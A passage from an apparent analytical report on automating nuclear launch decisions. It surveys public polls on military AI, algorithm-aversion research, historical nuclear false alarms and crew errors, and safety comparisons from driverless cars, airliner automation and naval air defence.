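| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 5.05 | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
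| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

People accept decision support more readily than automation, even when the software helps to choose whom to attack. The system that destroys enemy units by itself came last in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain. Real support may be a little weaker than these averages, because many respondents said they could not judge. In France, more than a quarter said so about all six uses, and people with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to skip the questions.

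On average, the same respondents strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Britons averaged 6.13 and Americans 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Yet Americans then rated a machine that makes such decisions on its own slightly above the midpoint. The question described it as a defence system on a battlefield, which may have made it sound more acceptable. A poll that measures only support for the principle will exaggerate how firmly people reject particular weapons.

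Moral objections were related to ratings of the fully autonomous system, but not to support for the six military uses taken together. People's general view of AI mattered much more. People who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher gave these uses about 0.45 points more support on average, after allowing for other attitudes.

Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive, but they were also slightly more supportive, by about 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. The same was true for the fully autonomous weapon on its own. The researchers suggest that people who consider AI dangerous may want their own country to have it because rivals will, or that some people see AI as important in both good and bad ways. A more mundane explanation is that some respondents give high ratings to almost everything, which would make all these answers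 rise together.

The risk questions behind this result covered unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence, but not how often AI makes mistakes. So the result doesn't mean that people who expect more malfunctions want more autonomous weapons.

### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to reject a machine's judgment even when it is at least as accurate as a person's. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In most of their experiments, participants could earn money for accurate predictions of how well business school applicants would do as students. They chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster, often themselves. Participants who had first seen the model make predictions, including some wrong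 ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

People in these experiments became averse to a machine because they saw it fail. Nobody has seen an automated launch system fail, so the original result does not explain why people distrust such systems now. It suggests that if one raised a well-publicised false alarm, the public might lose confidence in it faster than in a human officer who made the same mistake.

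Later studies found that the effect varies with the task and sometimes reverses. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), for example, that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Other studies reviewed by Rosendorf and his co-authors found that people rely on algorithms more as a task gets harder, but that patients prefer human doctors because they think a computer will overlook what is unusual about their case. In some experiments, participants also learn little about how accurate the human and the machine are, so picking the human may be a sensible guess.

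Two findings suggest that aversion to automation would be strong for nuclear weapons. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) found that people rejected algorithms more often when an error would have more serious consequences. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found the same reluctance in driving, legal, medical and military cases, partly because people think machines lack a complete mind. People were reluctant even when the machine's decision turned out well, but they minded less if the machine only advised a person. In practice, they may even trust such advice too readily, as *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found with robots.

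None of this shows that the public's belief about nuclear accidents is algorithm aversion. It would be only if an automated launch system could be at least as reliable as human control, and nobody knows whether one could. In the drone experiments, the clearest candidates for algorithm aversion are the third of participants who chose the pilot even though data showed that the autonomous drone was much safer. Choosing the pilot when the risks were equal is a less clear case because it sacrificed no accuracy.

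### What experts think

Experts also worry about new technology in nuclear forces. Onderco and Zutt, whose survey of 85 experts found fears of inadvertent escalation, also interviewed 14 decision-makers and concluded that the same technologies might create openings for disarmament. VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, a disarmament centre's summary of a talk they gave in 2020, reports that the vast majority of the experts considered AI, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles all destabilising, and hypersonic missiles the most disruptive. (The summary gives the number of experts as 427, perhaps the number they invited.)

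These experts' answers give little support to the public's more specific belief, because they were not comparing a computer with a president. AI could destabilise a nuclear balance while working perfectly, for example by helping one side find the other's hidden missiles. Jaeck (2021), in *Assessing Challenges and Opportunities in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to that comparison by consulting 11 experts, mostly from outside the West. They thought AI could reduce human error by pointing out failures, but that people must keep monitoring it. This is an argument for using AI to support human decisions, but it comes from a very small group.

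Experts and the public differ more clearly about the overall danger. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, experts estimated a 5 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045, about half the public's estimate. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave a much lower figure. The experts also estimated that reviews to find and fix the risks of accidental launch could cut the danger by 20 percent. They must therefore attribute at least a fifth of the danger to problems such reviews could correct, in forces where people still make the launch decision.

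### Distrust of the president

Sixty-one percent of Americans are also uneasy with the existing form of human control, the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. This unease is not evidence of support for automation. Someone who worries that one person could start a nuclear war probably wants more people involved in the decision, and an automated system would involve fewer. The worry may also be that a president would launch deliberately and unwisely, rather than by mistake.

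But this unease affects how to read any poll on AI and nuclear launch. A question that asks only whether AI should control nuclear weapons lets respondents compare AI with an ideal human decision-maker. If the alternative were the current president with ten minutes to decide, some might answer differently, and their answers would probably depend on whether they had voted for that president. A better poll would offer at least three choices: a president alone, a president who needs another official's agreement, and a computer. It would ask separately about software that only advises.

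### From drones to nuclear weapons

The drone experiments changed people's minds with data from previous operations. Nuclear launch has no such record, so a government could offer only simulations and test results, which the public might find less convincing. The probabilities would also be much smaller. People can easily see why a drone that misidentifies fewer civilians is better, but they may not respond in the same way to a drop in yearly risk from one in 5,000 to one in 10,000.

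The Nigerian scenario also differs from automated nuclear launch because a human commander has already decided to attack, and the computer only chooses what to hit. An automated launch system would decide whether to attack at all. Someone who wants a person to remain responsible for the decision to use force could therefore accept an autonomous drone but reject automated nuclear launch.

People also judge nuclear weapons by more than their results. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 Americans about military strikes that varied at random in weapon, expected civilian casualties and chance of success. Casualties mattered most, but when the other features were the same, respondents liked nuclear strikes least, even less than chemical or biological ones. Proof that computers launch fewer missiles by mistake than humans do might therefore persuade fewer people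 than the same proof about drones.

Finally, the drone in the American experiment belonged to a coalition that included the respondents' own country, and its mistakes would have killed Nigerian villagers. In the British experiments, the computer was Russian and the missiles could hit Britain. People who would accept a somewhat safer machine on their own side might not believe an enemy's claim that its machine was safer, and they would have more reason to fear its errors.

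## False alarms and human errors in nuclear forces

There have been no mistaken launches, but there have been false alarms, mishandled weapons and misconduct by crews. Declassified papers and official inquiries describe some of these incidents in detail. The incidents show fairly well how warning systems fail and how officers respond.

### How many warnings there were

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three levels of telephone conference in which American officers discussed possible attacks in the late 1970s. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at NORAD, the Pentagon, a backup command post and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more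 senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president.

In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Over those eighteen months, they averaged nearly seven routine conferences a day and about two a week on possible threats.

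Officers called routine conferences, which were not false alarms, when a sensor detected a real physical event that was plainly not a threat, or when someone had moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* described the same routine in 1985. The Pentagon opened a conference when NORAD's sensors detected a missile launch, and NORAD quickly told the other participants whether the missile threatened North America.

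The conferences on possible threats dealt with more ambiguous signals. Satellites compared the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier Soviet launches, and the military set them to be sensitive so they would not miss an attack. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) gives 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack from 1977 to 1984. That is the sum of NORAD's yearly counts of conferences on possible threats, including the 78 in 1979. Most of the 1,152 were therefore signals that duty officers examined and dismissed, and calling them all false alarms makes the system look much closer to disaster than it was.

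Only four threat assessment conferences took place between January 1979 and October 1980. Two concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and triggered a false report of a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon phoned William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told his superior that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes.

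Computer faults caused the other two. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth conference on 6 June 1980. That entry looks like a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (White House, 1980), a memo written that day, describes a response below that level.

By October 1980, nobody had convened a missile attack conference, because duty officers and generals had stopped the false alarms before they reached that stage. The counts therefore don't show how a president would respond to a false alarm that the officers believed.

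### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty (Wright, 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. Its designers had planned for targets a few thousand kilometres away, and nobody had programmed the computer to reject echoes from nearly 400,000 kilometres away. The echoes took about two and a half seconds to return, so the computer matched them to later radar pulses and placed the objects far too close.

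NORAD went to its highest alert level when the moon set off a false warning, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Officers had reason to doubt the warning because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They soon recognized it as false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, and the alarm went no further. Once engineers knew of the problem, they could easily program a computer to ignore the moon, but it would have been much harder to program one in advance to take Khrushchev's location into account.

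### Test data at NORAD, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. Data from a simulated attack that technicians were using to test NORAD's computers had somehow reached the live display.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the response in a top-secret memo to President Carter, which the White House filed with Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff did not at first recognize the data as false and followed the procedure for a mass raid. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. The threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*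 gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from a different moment.

The simulation was a common-cause failure because it created false reports from several kinds of sensor at once. Two command posts could bypass the computer that merged the reports, so the simulation did not fool everyone.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Accounts disagree about whether the nuclear forces went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) states that missile crews went on the highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019) also describes a full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but his account is probably more accurate because he was writing in secret to someone who could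 check it.

According to the National Security Archive, newspapers distorted what happened when they reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. Engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. Four months after the alarm, NORAD's commander still did not know whether human error, computer error or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million.

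The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials drafted a dismissive reply. Marshall Shulman, who advised the State Department on Soviet policy, objected that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and said the complacency about them disturbed him.

### A failed chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later showed more. SAC's officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any missile. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as his instructions required on any indication of attack. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screens later showed another attack from submarines.

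Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were false. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the procedure for such a conference included preparing a command aircraft in the Pacific for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. According to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, the episode lasted about half an hour.

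Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of the outgoing messages. People had also contributed to the error by choosing to test the lines with blank attack warnings and by not including enough checks on outgoing messages. GAO blamed the lack of adequate checks.

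The same fault had caused a smaller false alarm on 28 May. It recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and some bomber crews started their engines again. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail in tests. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that accounts of these events differ in places.

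Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and was a minute away from phoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Many accounts place these calls in November 1979, but they probably took place on 3 June 1980. Kimball gives the June date, the hour matches that of the June alarm, and the faulty chip behind that alarm produced numbers like 2,200.

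If the story is accurate, the president was about a minute from hearing of an attack that duty officers had already begun to doubt. But Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the false data at every step. GAO wrote that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, but did not explain how. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these alarms, argued that the outcome reassured officials too much. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse, commanders might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous.

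The senators also worried about a missed attack. Officers had been good at recognizing false data, but some confusion followed, and the report questions whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began during it.

After June, SAC required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Under the old instruction, the officer had acted much like a simple computer program, and false warnings from a faulty chip had set bomber crews moving twice in four days. NORAD also added error checks and stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages. But false warnings continued, as GAO told Congress in 1985.

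### The Soviet satellite alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), a siren sounded and a red screen flashed a warning of a missile strike, to which the system assigned its highest level of confidence. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recalls that it was a tense time because the United States was planning to deploy new missiles in Europe.

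Stanislav Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the operators could see the satellite's picture, which did not confirm the launches, and Petrov reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, which had entered service only nine months earlier, was not very reliable. A commission reportedly found that its software had misinterpreted the signal in difficult lighting.

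In the popular version, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz give much the same account, writing that he decided not to report the warning and that a report could have led Soviet leaders to retaliate immediately. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) suggests that without people like Petrov "we might already have had a global nuclear war", and adds that a computer in his place would have followed protocol.

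In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) considers the danger exaggerated. The computer had automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, so Petrov could not have kept it from his superiors. He added his judgment that it was false. Three higher command centres would also have assessed it, and Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), is certain that one of them would have recognized the error.

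His most important argument is that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning alone. Its radars could not detect missiles early enough, and it relied on enough weapons surviving an attack to retaliate. If the leaders believed a warning, they could issue a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

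Podvig's account of how close the Soviet Union came to launching is more convincing than the popular one, which assumes a launch policy the Soviet Union did not have. His confidence that somebody else would have caught the error is harder to justify. He acknowledges that almost no documents on Soviet incidents are available, so historians rely on memoirs and interviews. Frightened leaders also don't always follow procedures, and Podvig himself writes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

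A computer would have started a nuclear war that night if it had been programmed to launch missiles in response to a satellite warning, but not if it had been programmed to wait for explosions, as Soviet policy required.

### A Norwegian rocket and other Soviet alarms

On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian early-warning radar detected it, and the system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators, and the rocket was much larger than those Norway had launched from the site before. The radar had correctly detected a large rocket, and the mistake was in communication between people. The alarm ended when tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

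The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal for consulting the military and authorizing a preliminary command. If he did, this was the only one of these false alarms to reach a national leader. Podvig doubts that he used it, because no independent source with knowledge of the events confirmed his account and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to him a day after the launch. Nobody is known to have issued the preliminary command.

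Podvig also describes a Soviet alarm that resembled NORAD's test-data accident. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East wanted to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He ran the main computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and command centres as high as the General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed.

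In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. One obeyed, and the others recognized the mistake. That rate, roughly one in thirty, is the closest thing in the record to a measurement of how often people act on a false order. But the order was only to go on alert, and crews might have questioned a launch order more carefully. The centres may also have consulted each other.

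### Minot, Hawaii and the Indian missile

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber. They meant to load missiles with dummy warheads, but they took the wrong set from storage and skipped checks that would have revealed the error. The bomber stayed parked overnight, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where a ground crew noticed the warheads. By then, the warheads had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing. The main dangers were theft or an accident involving the aircraft, and the mistake brought nobody closer to a launch decision.

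This mistake went undiscovered for far longer than the false alarms at NORAD. A false alarm attracts attention immediately, and officers start looking for reasons to doubt it, but a warhead in the wrong place can go unnoticed until someone happens to look.

The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 began with a drill at the state's emergency agency. A supervisor played a recorded message that included the words "this is not a drill". An employee took it for a real warning, chose the live alert on his computer and confirmed the choice when prompted. People across the state received phone alerts to seek shelter from an incoming missile. The military confirmed within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had not prepared one. An expert quoted by Gulf News pointed out that the alert never reached the military's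 chain of command. It was therefore not close to prompting a launch decision.

The Indian accident of 9 March 2022 went further than any of these because a missile left its launcher. A BrahMos cruise missile without a live warhead flew for about seven minutes and landed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres inside the country. Pakistan's air force tracked it, but nobody stopped it, and Pakistan chose not to retaliate. India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedure.

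The launch shows that a crew in a nuclear-armed state can fire a missile at a nuclear-armed neighbour when no one has decided to attack, although this was not a nuclear launch and the safeguards on nuclear weapons are much stricter. Pakistan's officers had to judge within minutes what the missile was and whether more would follow.

### How reliable the crews are

The US military screens people who work with nuclear weapons and removes, or decertifies, those it considers unreliable. From 1975 to 1977 it removed about 5,000 of some 118,000 people each year, or roughly 4 percent, according to figures the Pentagon gave Congress. In 1977 it removed 1,365 people for drug abuse, 256 for alcohol abuse and 1,289 for physical, mental or character problems. Most of the others had been negligent, broken the law or shown contempt for it.

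These figures count people judged unreliable, not errors. Most were guards, mechanics and weapons handlers who could not have launched anything, and the military may have removed many of them before they made a mistake at work. A higher number could mean worse crews or stricter supervision. Still, the military found thousands of unreliable people a year in a programme meant to select only reliable ones, and it presumably missed others.

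In January 2014, the US Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency exams. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into drug use. Some officers had texted each other the answers, and others had known and said nothing. The Air Force suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders treated anything below 100 as a failure, and many officers seem to have cheated to get a perfect score when they could have passed honestly.

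The exams covered launch procedures and code handling, so the scandal raised doubts about whether crews knew their jobs as well as their scores suggested. It also weakens the case for relying on two officers to check each other, because two officers who got their answers from the same text message could share the same gap in knowledge, a human form of common-cause failure.

An automated launch system would eliminate problems such as drinking and cheating only in the jobs it replaced. People would still have to maintain and guard the missiles and load and test the software, and unreliable people could do harm in those jobs.

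### Human error or machine error?

The table groups the main incidents by what went wrong first.

| Origin | Incident | What stopped it | Time taken | Nearest point to a launch decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software misread a natural signal | Thule, 1960 | Officers' doubts | Short, but no firm figure | NORAD on its highest alert |
| Software misread a natural signal | Soviet satellite, 1983 | Petrov's judgment and the satellite picture | Minutes | Alarm reached the General Staff |
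| Hardware fault | NORAD chip, 3 June 1980 | Officers compared the warning with sensor data | Minutes | Bomber crews started engines, and Brzezinski nearly called the president |
| Test data on a live system | NORAD, 1979 | Officers compared the warning with sensor data | 6 to 8 minutes | Fighters and a command aircraft took off |
| Message not passed on | Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Tracking of the rocket's path | Minutes | Yeltsin may have opened his terminal |
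| Handling error | Minot, 2007 | Ground crew at the destination | About 36 hours | None |
| Misunderstood drill | Hawaii, 2018 | Military confirmed there was no missile | Minutes, but 38 for the public correction | None |
| Crew broke procedure | Indian missile, 2022 | Nothing stopped the missile, and Pakistan held back | About 7 minutes of flight | A missile without a live warhead landed in Pakistan |

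Nearly every case involves both human and machine error, so counting the rows is a poor way to judge which fails more often. In 1979, people ran a test on a computer that was also handling live warnings, and the computer displayed the result as an attack. In Hawaii, an employee misunderstood a drill, and the software let one person alert the whole state with a couple of clicks. An investigator can trace any machine fault to a designer or manager, and many human errors to equipment that made them easy, so the totals depend on how far back the investigator goes.

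Early explanations are also unreliable. The 1979 false alarm was blamed on a careless operator and a "wrong tape", but months later NORAD's commander could not explain it. In Hawaii, an employee was first reported to have pressed the wrong button, but he had meant to send the alert. India first blamed its equipment and later its officers. A tally based on news reports from the first few days would have misclassified several of these cases.

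If a computer had controlled the launch, it would have made no difference in the Minot and Hawaii cases, because those mistakes had nothing to do with the launch decision. In the NORAD cases, a computer acting on NORAD's processed warnings could have launched in both 1979 and 1980, but it would not have launched in either year if it had also required the satellites and radars to report missiles directly.

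Officers caught both of NORAD's errors by comparing the processed warning with raw sensor data. A computer could make the same comparison quickly and without panicking, so these cases do not show that only a person could have stopped the alarms. The officers did, however, notice a kind of failure that nobody had planned for. NORAD's engineers added their automatic checks after officers had found the problem, and GAO warned that no system can be built to cover every exception.

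### What the record leaves out

Much of the record is secret or was never written down. Historians learned of the alarm of 28 May 1980 only decades later, from declassified papers. NORAD estimated that its computers and communications equipment sent false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no count before June 1980. Podvig thinks the most serious Soviet incidents are probably known, though he can't be sure. Almost no comparable information is public about China, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel.

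The serious cases are also few, and some are not independent, since one faulty chip produced three of the American alarms. The record is subject to survivorship bias as well. If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear war, there might be no historians left to count it, so we would expect the record to contain only alarms that ended well. This bias is weaker for small accidents, because many people could survive a single mistaken launch and report it.

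The good human record also depended on conditions that may not last. Officers doubted the warnings partly because they knew the systems were unreliable, and partly because they expected a long crisis before any nuclear war. If better software made false alarms rarer, officers might be more inclined to believe the next one. During a real crisis, they could no longer dismiss a warning on the grounds that no crisis had preceded it.

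The record also contains no automated launch system, though the Soviet Union considered running one. Documents cited by Podvig show that officials in the 1980s discussed letting Perimeter order a launch automatically during a period of threat, and telling the enemy that they had switched it on. Schwartz and Horowitz later used a similar threat in their surveys. The idea did not get enough support from the leadership, and the system never ran in that mode. Several of these false alarms could have triggered a badly designed automated system, but no real one has ever been exposed to a false alarm.

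## How automation and people compare in other dangerous work

In some kinds of dangerous work, unlike nuclear launch, investigators can count accidents under both human and automated control. Driverless cars provide the best numbers. Aviation and air defence allow fewer direct comparisons, but investigators have explained failures in both fields in detail, and some resemble NORAD's false alarms.

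### Driverless cars

By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95 percent less frequent, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

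| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. That probably explains why rear-end crashes fell least, since a car that never tailgates can still be hit from behind by a distracted driver while stopped at a red light.

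In 2025, Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo reported the same 96 percent reduction in injury crashes at intersections then, so the advantage has held as the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

The company has a stake in these results, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless and test vehicles and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent below the human drivers' rate of 4.06. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo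 13 times and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Without the estimate of unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area, and the two rates cover different years. Waymo does much better than people on either benchmark, but the fivefold gap between the human rates is a reason for caution in fields with worse data.

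Critics also question whether the comparison is fair. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 driverless crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated, a measure that does not depend on passengers, also fell by 82 percent. Both studies exclude motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo has a model of a sober, attentive driver but cannot calculate a crash rate from it because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. For nuclear weapons, a trained crew would be a fairer human benchmark than the average motorist.

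Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean only about six over that distance.

The results also apply only to Waymo. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all companies. Its results are in the same direction as Waymo's figures on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but they cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often overall.

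Two other companies' test programmes ended after accidents. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its software detected her more than five seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The employee who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone. In 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, as it normally did after one, dragging the pedestrian along the road.

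### Warnings and flight control in airliners

Airliners in working order once flew into mountains fairly often because their crews did not know where they were. The first ground-proximity warning systems measured the distance to the ground and sounded an alarm if it was shrinking too fast. The United States required them after a crash near Washington killed 92 people in December 1974. Later versions compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, so they can warn of a mountain ahead. Such accidents have since become much rarer, though better navigation and training also helped.

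Pilots still fly the aircraft when these alarms sound. Another system warns of collisions between aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed the system while the other followed a controller's instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. They would have survived if both crews had followed the system. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the system when it conflicts with the controller.

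Flight protection goes further by overriding the pilots. On modern Airbus airliners, the computers normally refuse commands that would stall the aircraft or roll it too steeply. This helps prevent loss of control, but it relies on accurate data. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The software's filter let some of them through, and the computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The aircraft was at 37,000 feet, so the pilots had room to recover.

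A similar fault occurred in the Boeing 737 MAX much closer to the ground. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when its angle became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor MCAS relied on read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain pulled it back up more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, but had assumed they would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor that moved the tail. The day before, a different crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them work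 out what to do.

Boeing and the regulators then told airlines how to respond, but kept the aircraft flying. In March 2019 another bad sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew switched off the motor as instructed, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The redesigned software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, much as the US military looks for agreement between satellites and radars.

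### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, the most advanced naval air defence system of its day. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate.

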